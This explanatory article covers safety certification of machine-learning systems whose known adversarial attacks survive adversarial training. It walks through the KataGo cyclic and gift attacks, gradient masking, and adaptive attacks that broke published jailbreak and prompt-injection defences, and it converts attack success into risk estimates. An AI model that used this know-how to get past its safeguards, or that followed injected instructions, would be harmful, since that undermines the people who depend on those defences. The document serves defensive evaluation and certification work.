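# Safety certification of AI systems whose known adversarial attacks still work after adversarial training

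## What a safety certificate says, and what adversarial training fixes

A safety certificate is an approval, from a regulator or an accredited body, that a product meets stated safety requirements under stated conditions. Airliners and many medical devices need such approval before sale, and some of these products now contain machine-learning models. Attackers can deliberately make these models fail. A developer who learns of an attack usually trains the model on examples of it, but the attack or a close variant often still works afterwards. The certifying authority must then decide whether it can approve a product with a known weakness that training has not fully removed. That depends on what a certificate means and how much of the weakness the training removed.

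### What the authority asserts

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Designers reduce risk with controls, and the risk that remains is the residual risk. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. ISO/IEC expressly reject the popular use of "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. Every product carries some hazard and therefore some residual risk, so somebody has to judge whether that risk is tolerable.

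For a driverless truck in a warehouse, the hazard is the moving truck, the harm is a collision with a worker, and the severity may be death. The control is a camera with a model that recognises people and triggers the brakes. Someone might find a printed pattern that makes the model overlook anyone wearing it on a jacket. A separate sensor that stops the truck for any obstacle would be a compensating control, which is a safeguard outside the model that limits the harm when the model is fooled.

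ISO/IEC rank design that removes the hazard or lowers the risk first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Design ranks first because measures built into the product will probably keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. Retraining the model changes its design, but it deserves the top rank only if the protection lasts, which is in doubt for adversarial attacks.

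To get a type certificate for an aircraft under US federal regulations (eCFR), an applicant submits the design, test reports and computations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must then find that the design meets the airworthiness requirements, or that other factors provide an equivalent level of safety where it doesn't. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. If a design is so novel that the rules lack adequate standards for it, the FAA writes special conditions. Machine learning could be one such case. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed existing aerospace standards to assess whether they are compatible with machine learning.

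The US Food and Drug Administration weighs a medical device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury under the conditions of use on its label (*Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval*, 2019). ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international risk-management standard for these devices, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

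None of these authorities certifies that a product has no defects, so a known weakness does not by itself rule out approval. Each approval covers only the environment and uses that the applicant has declared, which aviation and road rules call the operational design domain. The safety case is the document that uses the evidence to make a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in those conditions.

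### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial attack is an input or behaviour that someone chooses to make an AI system fail. For example, a spammer can replace the Latin letter "e" in a text message with the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it. The reader notices nothing, but the spam filter receives a different character. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tried such look-alike letters on a filter they had built from the language model BERT. The filter caught 99.0% of ordinary spam but 41.3% of the disguised spam. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) recounts the best-known demonstration with images, in which a barely visible change to a photograph led a model to label it as a gibbon.

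Adversarial training puts attacked inputs, with their correct labels, into the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the aim its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an input and *y* its correct label. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model is when its parameters are *θ*. The attacker may add to *x* any change *δ* from the allowed set 𝒮, which might contain all changes that shift no pixel by more than a small amount. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause on one input. The expectation 𝔼 averages this loss over the population of inputs and labels, and the outer minimum means that the developer looks for parameters that make the average as small as possible. If the developer could get it close to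 zero, practically no change in 𝒮 would fool the model, whichever attack produced it.

In practice nobody computes the inner maximum of a large network exactly. Developers put an attack algorithm in its place. Write *A*(*x*) for the change that the algorithm finds. Training then lowers the left side of the following inequality, while safety depends on the right:

$$L(\theta,\,x+A(x),\,y)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

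The left side can fall almost to zero while the right side stays high. Each training step corrects the model on the attacked inputs in the data and on nearby inputs, because similar inputs tend to get similar outputs. Inputs far from those examples don't contribute to the correction. Training also changes which inputs are the worst case, since new parameters have new weak points. Examples collected against the old model may be harmless to the new one, while other examples make it fail.

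Research on image classifiers shows how wide the gap can become. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that needs little computation, since it takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, which searches the same set 𝒮 more thoroughly. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes models whose accuracy under PGD dropped abruptly to 0% during FGSM training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that this collapse happened in one network at about the thirteenth pass through the data. Accuracy against FGSM rose sharply just as accuracy against PGD fell, so a developer who tested only with FGSM would have recorded an improvement.

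A better search narrows this gap. Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, and their models still correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small colour photographs under the strongest attacks they tried. But even the best search can't extend the result beyond 𝒮, so a model trained to resist small changes to pixel values isn't guaranteed to handle a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign.

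### Three results of targeted training

Targeted training is adversarial training on examples of one known attack, done to stop that attack. A residual vulnerability is a known weakness that people can still exploit after this training. It can take three forms, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports all three in one line of programs that play the board game Go.

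Sometimes the original attack keeps working at a lower rate. A fixed-attack test, which replays the attack as it was before the retraining, is enough to measure this. When Salman and colleagues retrained their filter on all nine of their attacks, it caught 99.5% of the spam with look-alike letters, up from 41.3%. Retraining made little difference to spam with invisible characters, 5.4% of which got past the filter afterwards, compared with 5.1% before. When an attack survives like this, the reviewer asks how much harm it can do, whether controls outside the model limit that harm, and whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The success rate alone is not enough to decide this, because one success in twenty is enough for an attacker who can send thousands of messages.

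In other cases the original attack fails but a variant from the same class succeeds. A class is a family of attacks that exploit the same weakness in different forms. FGSM and PGD belong to the same class because both follow the slope of the loss. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) gives results for five detectors of faked images after training on FGSM. FGSM then succeeded at most 1.4% of the time, but PGD succeeded between 7.9% and 72.0% of the time, and more than half the time against four of the five. All five would have passed a fixed-attack test that used FGSM. Finding such variants takes an adaptive attack, which the tester redesigns or retrains against the hardened system.

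Here the training has dealt with the examples but not the underlying weakness, so the reviewer should not count it as a control on that hazard. The applicant has to redesign the model, add a compensating control or narrow the operating conditions, because another round of the same training may only produce another variant. This outcome is common but not inevitable. Salman and colleagues also trained a filter on just two attacks, inserted characters and invisible ones. On five other unseen ways of tampering with characters, it came within 2.3 percentage points of the filter trained on everything. A reviewer can find out which case applies only by testing.

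The remaining possibility is that the attack belongs to a different class. The filter trained on two attacks caught 79.7% of the spam with look-alike letters, 19.8 points below the fully trained filter. Its training had not included look-alike letters, so its developers had not failed at what they set out to do. The fix can stand, but the claim made for it needs attention. The new attack gets its own entry in the hazard analysis, and the certificate should name the attack classes the testers covered instead of claiming general robustness. The boundaries between classes are partly a matter of judgement. Salman and colleagues also counted reordered text as structurally different from the training attacks, but the gap there was only 4.0 points.

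### Accidents and attacks

This problem could fall under either safety or security, and the boundary between the two fields is defined in more than one way. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from deliberate harm. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), named after the Chinese word for both ideas, instead distinguishes harm the system does to its environment, which is a safety matter, from harm the environment does to the system, which is a security matter. The patterned jacket in the warehouse is a security problem under the first definition but both a safety and a security problem under the second, because a person subverts the truck and the truck then injures a person.

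The separation between safety and security has good historical reasons. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, trace much of it to the fields' different assumptions. Safety engineering, which is more than seventy years old, assumes random, unintentional failures and a well-meaning operator. Under those assumptions, past failure rates are a fair guide to future ones. Security engineering assumes intelligent opponents who change their methods. According to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), an engineer guarantees that a system will work if its surroundings meet certain assumptions, but in security those surroundings include attackers who try to break the assumptions.

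Security assessors rate exploitability, or how easily someone can use a vulnerability in practice, instead of estimating the probability of failure, as a safety engineer would. The rating makes sense only relative to an attacker budget, meaning the time, computing power, skill, access and equipment that assessors allow the attacker in the test.

Different working habits also keep safety and security engineering apart. Johnson and Kelly describe large safety teams working in separate offices from small, overstretched security teams. Safety engineers value openness, while security engineers accept concealment as a legitimate control. They clash over certification because attackers can use a transparent safety argument to find the system's weaknesses. Several major security patches can also appear in less time than it takes to fully reanalyze the system.

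The usual methods of safety and security engineering don't fit an attack that still works after adversarial training. The attacker chooses the moment and the input, so safety engineers have no stable failure rate to work with. Security engineers are used to fixing a vulnerability with a patch, but this flaw lies in what the model has learned, and retraining may fix it only partly. The closest safety concept, ISO/IEC's "reasonably foreseeable misuse", covers the predictable behaviour of users, and a stranger wearing a jacket printed with an adversarial pattern is not clearly a user.

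Rule-makers draw the line between safety and security in different places. ISO has medical device manufacturers handle data and systems security in the same process as risks from electricity and moving parts. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), the EU's AI Act covers unintentional causes of failure under "robustness" and deliberate ones under "cybersecurity". EU law therefore places what machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness under cybersecurity.

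### The other meaning of "certified"

Machine-learning papers use the word "certified" for something else again. "Certified robustness" there means a robustness proof: a mathematical guarantee that a model's output cannot change under a defined set of input changes. For a classifier *F* and an input *x*, the usual statement is that

$$\|x'-x\|\le r\ \Rightarrow\ F(x')=F(x)$$

A certificate for an input *x* guarantees that the model gives every input *x′* within distance *r* of *x* the same label as *x*. Several methods, including randomized smoothing, calculate *r*. The guarantee covers every attack within that radius, including attacks not yet invented. Adversarial training, however extensive, does not provide this guarantee.

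The proof is still very different from a regulator's approval. An authority judges a whole product, in its operating conditions, by the harm it might do. The proof covers only a model's output under one kind of change, often for a single input, and does not establish that the output is harmless or correct. In the warehouse, it could hold for a camera image in which the model has already missed the worker, and would then guarantee only that the model still misses the worker after small changes to the image. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a classifier which gives every input the same label, with the same confidence, would have a proof for every input and be useless. An input that an attacker has already altered can have one too. They worry that deployers who read "certified" as "secure" will drop their other defences. It helps to call the mathematical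 result a robustness proof and to keep "certificate" for the authority's approval.

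## Measuring what still works after the training

When a developer reports that targeted training has stopped an attack, a reviewer has to find out whether an attacker could get round the fix. The work has seven steps:

1. Freeze the hardened model, so that every test applies to the version the certificate will cover.
2. Replay the old attack.
3. Retrain the old attack against the hardened model.
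4. Restart the search for attacks from a different point.
5. Raise the attacker budget.
6. Report how often the attacks succeed and what they cost the attacker.
7. Test for lost accuracy and new weaknesses.

The fixed-attack test consists of replaying the old attack, and the adaptive test combines retraining, restarting and raising the budget. Researchers have run both tests on KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, and their results show what each step can reveal.

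### KataGo and the attack on it

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, describes it as the number of moves the search evaluates. More visits make KataGo stronger and slower. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a KataGo network from December 2023 plays above the best human level at 64 visits, so its results at 512, 4,096 or 65,536 visits come from a very strong player.

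The attack comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023). The attacker is a Go program with gray-box access to KataGo, so it could run KataGo's network on any board position and get the output, but could not read the network's weights or calculate gradients through them. Anyone who can run a copy of KataGo has at least this much access. The attacker trained by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves and using KataGo's network to predict the replies.

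Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could still lose it the game, and trained a new attacker against the patched version. The new attacker won all 1,048 test games against the patched network without search, using a completely different strategy called the cyclic attack. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a danger that KataGo does not detect until too late. The attack won 97% of games against the strongest network of 2022 at 4,096 visits and still won 72% at ten million visits, although the attacking program loses to human amateurs.

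### Replaying and retraining

KataGo's developer began targeted training in December 2022. At first 0.08% of the games KataGo played against itself, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from hand-written positions that contained the cyclic pattern. In the fixed-attack test, the original attacker never won against the hardened network.

Tseng and colleagues continued training that attacker against the hardened network, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This took 8% of the computing power used to train the defended network, and the winning strategy was only a slight variant of the old one. They give the 92% figure without a visit count, which makes it hard to interpret. In their detailed results for the December 2023 network, a retrained cyclic attacker won 65% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536.

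In February 2024 the developer added positions from the newest attacks to the training. The cyclic attacker that had won 65% of games at 4,096 visits won 3% against the May 2024 network. That network would have passed another fixed-attack test, but another round of retraining produced an attacker that builds a larger ring and beat it in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, recounts that Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied this attacker's games and then used the same idea to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, on his third attempt and with no computer help during play. Once somebody has found the attack, a skilled person may be able to use it without any computing resources.

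The developer's hand-written positions might have been too few or too similar. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran nine rounds of attack and defence on the 2022 network. In each round they trained KataGo on a mix of games, 18% against the latest attacker and 82% against itself, and then trained the attacker against the hardened KataGo. Given 256 visits, each hardened network soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. The last network also beat all the earlier attackers. The researchers then trained a new attacker that KataGo had not trained against, and it won 59% of games against the last network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

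Every attacker in the nine rounds exploited a ring of stones. The variants look almost the same to a human, and a player who knows how to stop one can stop the others. KataGo had seen thousands of examples and still didn't generalise from one variant to the next, so the underlying weakness remained.

### Restarting the search

Retraining an existing attacker tends to find variants of its old attack. To find a different kind, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the attacker, from before it had discovered the cyclic pattern, and trained it against the December 2023 network. This produced what they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that should have died survives. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.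 Its win rate falls quickly above about 1,000 visits, and Pelrine could reproduce the attack only against KataGo at a single visit.

The researchers used the same early version to test the network from the nine rounds. This attacker had not played against any of the intermediate networks, so it better represents an outsider with access only to the final network. It was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the network. Again using a form of the cyclic attack, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another attacker, which started from the original cyclic one, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Together with the 42% win rate of the final attacker in the series, these results mean that the nine rounds made successful attacks harder to find at high visit counts but did not eliminate them.

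A restart also guards against bad luck. The attackers in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did poorly against the networks they were training to beat, but the final attacker beat all of those networks, even at high visit counts. A reviewer who saw only the earlier runs could have wrongly concluded that the networks were robust. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers got stuck refining the first partly successful strategy they found. Progress can also be sudden. The original cyclic attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day's work by one graphics processor) before it abruptly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. Failed attack runs are therefore weak evidence of robustness, and a single failed run is very weak evidence.

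The same caution applies to comparisons between products. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes card-game programs that were closely matched against each other but 28 percentage points apart against an attacker trained to exploit them. Ordinary performance was clearly a poor guide to robustness. The size of the gap is less certain, because the experiment used only one attack run per defence and some of the difference may be due to chance.

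### Success against cost

An attack's success rate means little without the conditions of the test. The table gives the main results of Tseng and colleagues. Its last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker with that used to train the KataGo network it faced.

| Network under attack | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training cost as a share of the network's |
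|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before targeted training | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| 2022, before targeted training | Original cyclic | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
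| After nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |

The hardened networks did better than the 2022 network. None of the new attackers reached 97% at 4,096 visits, and the separately trained one was almost harmless at that setting. Targeted training protected the networks against attackers with limited resources, but not against those with more.

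The compute figures depend heavily on what the researchers count. Their figure for each attacker includes the compute used to train the older attacker from which it started. The attacker with the larger ring took 3,671 GPU-days in total, but only 293 of those went into the retraining, or 0.7% of the compute used for the May 2024 network. Someone who already has the published older attacker would need only those 293 GPU-days. The figures for the networks also include all the compute KataGo used to learn Go in the first place. The network from the nine rounds took 28,296 GPU-days, of which about 6,600 were for the defence. The separately trained attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of that network's total and 21% of the compute used for its defence. An applicant should report the absolute amount of compute an attack takes, both with and without the compute used to produce materials that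 are already public.

Tseng and colleagues also propose a formal measure of robustness, which they call training-compute robustness. For a model *M* and a success rate *s*, it is the lowest cost at which somebody could train an attacker that beats *M* at least that often:

$$C_s(M)=\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\big\{\mathrm{cost}(T)\,:\,\Pr[A_T \text{ beats } M]\ge s\big\}$$

Here 𝒯 is the set of all training methods open to an attacker, and *A*<sub>*T*</sub> is the attacker that method *T* produces. The definition also limits the attacker to the same computing power per move as the model. Nobody can try every method in 𝒯, so a successful test gives only an upper bound on the compute needed to train an attacker. The run that won 81% of games means that *C*<sub>0.8</sub> for that network at 512 visits is at most 1,401 GPU-days, but a better training method might need far less. A certifying authority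 would want a lower bound, which testing cannot provide.

The first measurement of the December 2023 KataGo network understated its weakness. The retrained cyclic attacker won 27% of games against it at 65,536 visits, after 1,098 GPU-days of retraining. The attacker with the larger ring, trained for 293 GPU-days against a different network, later won 35% against the same December network at the same number of visits.

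For this reason the budget should go up in stages, and the applicant should report the result at each stage. If the success rate is still climbing when the budget runs out, the last figure reflects the budget more than the model. The attacker with the larger ring was still improving when the researchers stopped its training because games at higher visit counts required too much compute. The separately trained attacker had levelled off, but even a plateau is not conclusive, because the original attack began to work very suddenly.

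### Changing the network instead

KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from its convolutional network, a design used by most Go programs of its generation. Such a network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might fail to track a large ring, whereas a transformer can relate any two points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go at a professional level, and it won two of three games against professional players. The original attacker, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retraining took a lot of compute, at 409 GPU-days compared with 563 for the transformer itself. The experiment rules out convolution as the sole cause. The researchers now suspect the training method, in which a program plays only opponents that choose moves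 the same way it does.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates the two designs. The probability of a successful attack fell from 70.44% with a purely convolutional network to 23.91% with theirs. These figures come from 24 games that the original cyclic attacker had played, so they are fixed-attack results, and the transformer experiment shows how much such results can change after retraining. KataGo has since adopted transformers too, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. Measurements on the older networks, good or bad, do not carry over to the new ones, so a reviewer would have to start again by freezing the new version.

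Tseng and colleagues also pointed to methods that train a program against a population of different opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of two such methods, League and PSRO, in a two-player fighting game. Most of the resulting players were harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player setting. A newly trained attacker still learned to beat each of them more than half the time, and human testers could defeat them fairly consistently with simple tactics.

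### Gradient masking

A test can also go wrong because the attack algorithm has stopped working properly. In the notation of the previous section, one step of PGD, the many-step attack on image classifiers, is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta_t,\,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ gives the slope of the loss, *α* is the step size, and Π brings the result back into the allowed set 𝒮 if the step has left it. The attack depends entirely on the slope, so if the slope is zero or mostly noise, the attack stays where it is or moves almost at random, even when 𝒮 contains many changes that would fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking.

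Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the image reaches the model. The rounding usually erases a tiny change to a pixel, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD fails. A slightly larger change still pushes the pixel to the next level and can fool the model as before. The measured success rate falls to almost zero, but an attacker can still succeed by trying random changes or by building the attack on a similar model without the rounding. Adversarial training can produce the same effect unintentionally, as it did in the models that collapsed during FGSM training.

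A reviewer can check for masking by giving the attack more steps. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raised the number from 10 to 500, and the accuracy of two earlier defences, MART and UIAT, dropped sharply, so a ten-step test would have overrated both. The method proposed in the paper held up better, including against attacks that used other loss functions. But attacks that all follow gradients can all fail for the same reason, so the reviewer should add one that doesn't use them. The reviewer can also remove the limit on the size of the change. An attacker who may replace the whole image can always succeed, so if the attack still fails, the attack algorithm is at fault.

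In Go, the old attacker had low win rates after KataGo's targeted training because it kept playing its old strategy. Gradient masking does not explain these results, since the attackers never used KataGo's gradients.

### Published defences, tested again

Computer vision researchers learned these lessons years ago. Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke defences published at leading conferences, often with variants of simple, known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers of defences for language models have since forgotten these lessons. Many of these developers test against a fixed collection of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack algorithm without adapting it to the defence.

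Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, and others to stop prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work from gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers. The published attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

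Three of the 12 defenses relied on training against known attacks, which makes them the closest parallel to targeted training. One had reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and an adaptive search raised this to 96%. The attacks on the other two succeeded in every case. Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to training on attacks prepared in advance. In their view, adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the developer searches for new attacks throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack that the search covers. The nine rounds in Go fall between training on fixed attacks and searching continuously, because the attacker adapted only between rounds. The network gained some robustness but did not become secure.

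More than 500 people took part in the human testing. On a selected subset of the tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers as a group succeeded every time. This compares one program with hundreds of people combined, so it does not show that a typical person is the better attacker. It does mean that an applicant who relies only on automated attacks will miss some weaknesses.

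These results don't answer all of a certifier's questions. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers generous computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much of it they would need. They also warn against ranking the defences by their figures, since the tests differed. Their practice of checking successful attacks by hand is worth copying, because the automated graders that judge whether an attack has succeeded are models that an attack can also fool.

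Some defences keep part of their benefit in adaptive tests. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking and a defending language model against each other. The training reduced the success rates of three established jailbreak methods from 45–62% to 7–25%. The reduction is large, but the defence's developers ran the test themselves, using general-purpose methods designed by other researchers. By the standard of Nasr and colleagues, this is a mild adaptive test, and a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

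*AutoDojo* (2026), an automated benchmark for prompt injection, rewrites its attacks until they get past whatever defence is in place. Training a detector on those attacks improves it, but the benchmark then runs the same search against the improved detector. The two defences that held up best restricted which sources a model may take information from when it uses a tool such as an email program, and did not try to recognise malicious text. These restrictions resemble compensating controls.

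### Lost accuracy and new weaknesses

Targeted training can make a model worse at its ordinary work. The network from the nine rounds was 107 Elo points weaker than the 2022 network it started from when both played at 4,096 visits. A gap of that size on the Elo rating scale means the stronger player should win about 65% of games, and the older network won 66%. The hardened network was still far stronger than any human, so a Go player would hardly notice the loss. A device that reads medical scans could miss more tumours after a comparable loss, even when nobody is attacking it.

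The size of the loss depends on the mix of training data. In trial runs, Tseng and colleagues varied the share of data that came from ordinary games. At 80% or less, KataGo's general play often became much worse. At 95% or more, it learned to resist the attack more slowly. They settled on about 90%. KataGo's developer cared more about general strength and kept the share of games that started from adversarial positions below 1%. Neither choice is wrong, but an applicant should say which balance it chose and measure ordinary accuracy on the same frozen version that it uses in the attack tests. For detectors, the loss often takes the form of false alarms. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested could not have caught many of the successful injections without flagging much more harmless text.

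It is harder to tell whether the training has created a new weakness or only uncovered an old one. The weakness behind the gift attack was probably there before the training, although the attack appeared after a year of targeted training and its attacker never won a game against the 2022 network, even when that network had only four visits. When KataGo's developer examined older networks, they too misjudged the board positions the attacker had produced. The attacker was probably too specialised to steer an older network into the weakness. To settle such a question, a tester has to run a fresh attack against the model from before the training as well as the one after it, rather than only replay the new attack on the old model.

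### From Go to sensors and scans

KataGo's defences failed even though, as Tseng and colleagues point out, Go ought to be an easy game to defend. KataGo's ordinary play is far above human level, whereas many vision and language models struggle to match people. An attacker can only place a stone on a free point or pass. Because Go is a contest, playing well and resisting an opponent are in principle the same skill, so there need be no trade-off between them. The developers also knew exactly which weakness they had to remove, and an amateur can learn to avoid it. The failure is a reason to doubt claims that a few rounds of targeted training have secured a system that is harder to defend.

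The percentages do not carry over to vehicle cameras or medical imaging. KataGo can search longer before it moves, and several of the attacks lose most of their effectiveness when it does. A vehicle's camera model typically has a fraction of a second to give one answer per image. But a Go attacker controls its moves perfectly, while a printed pattern has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. An attacker who wants to alter a medical scan first needs access to the scanner or the files.

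The Go attackers also played a very large number of practice games against an exact copy of their target. Someone attacking a closed medical device may have no copy to practise on, which helps the defender, though perhaps less than it seems. The final attacker from the nine rounds had trained against a different KataGo network, yet without further training it won 36% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. An applicant who wants credit for keeping a model secret should therefore build attacks on similar models and measure how many work on the real one.

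## Turning a surviving attack into a risk estimate

An adaptive test measures how often an attacker with a stated budget succeeds. The authority has to judge risk, which also depends on how often people attack the product and how much harm a successful attack does. Safety engineers and security engineers estimate these factors differently, and an applicant whose model has a residual vulnerability needs both approaches.

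### Probability and severity

Under ISO's standard for medical devices, the manufacturer estimates a risk by giving one value to the probability of harm and another to its severity, then compares the result with the criteria for acceptable risk. Some engineers multiply the two values to get an expected harm, such as injuries per year. Others rate each on a scale and use a matrix that marks the acceptable combinations.

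The FAA's guidance on the systems of large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures into five classes of severity and gives a numerical limit on the probability of each.

| Class | Typical effect on people other than the flight crew | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
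| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The limit for catastrophic failures, about one in a billion flight hours, goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and blamed roughly a tenth of them on aircraft systems. They concluded that all of Concorde's systems together should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. They later assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic system failures, and divided the allowance equally among them:

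$$10^{-6}\times\tfrac{1}{10}\times\tfrac{1}{100}=10^{-9}$$

The FAA accepts a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", and not if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It also doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Engineers can measure how often a pump wears out, but an adversarial attack has no such stable rate. A successful attack in testing arguably also counts as experience that the failure can occur.

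Attacks can also make risk estimates for backup systems too low. Suppose each of two cameras misses an obstacle once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if both cameras run the same model, one printed pattern may make both miss the obstacle, and the second camera then adds almost no protection. The FAA warns that the independence that engineers assume may not exist in practice, and it asks applicants to look for common causes of failure.

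### Exploitability

Security assessors have no failure rate to use, so they score exploitability instead. The FDA, for instance, holds that neither past data nor models can give the likelihood of a cyber incident. One tool it suggests to device manufacturers is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, whose scores depend on whether the attacker needs physical access or can work over a network, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, whether a user has to take some action, and whether working attack code exists. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, has a similar rating called attack potential, and road vehicle engineers rate attack feasibility.

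Such a rating can go out of date quickly. An assessor who rated the KataGo attacks only by how hard they were to discover would have badly overrated the protection, because a Go expert could use one unaided once it had been found.

### From attempts to harm

A rating of "high exploitability" does not say how many people will be hurt. To connect it with a safety assessment, an applicant can write the expected harm per year, *H*, as a chain:

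$$H = N\times s\times h$$

*N* is the number of attempts per year, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm from a success. Terrorism analysts use the same product for a single attack. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) gives it as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, times its consequences.

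Targeted training mainly affects *s*, which the applicant must measure with an adaptive test. More targeted training cut one cyclic attacker's win rate against KataGo from 65% to 3%, which would count in the chain as a 95% reduction in risk. But the attacker's win rate was 75% after retraining, and using that figure for *s* shows no reduction.

Adversarial training does not change *h*, because a truck that fails to recognise a worker hits the worker just as hard as before. Compensating controls, such as the separate obstacle sensor, can reduce *h*.

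The effect on *N* is uncertain because training might deter attackers by making attacks require more effort, or they might switch to a variant. Ezell and colleagues cite an assessment that countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles strongly deter terrorists from using such missiles on airliners. But a defender can rarely know whether the adversary has noticed a new defence, they write, so they advise showing decision-makers both the original and revised estimates. An applicant who claims that hardening will deter attackers should do the same.

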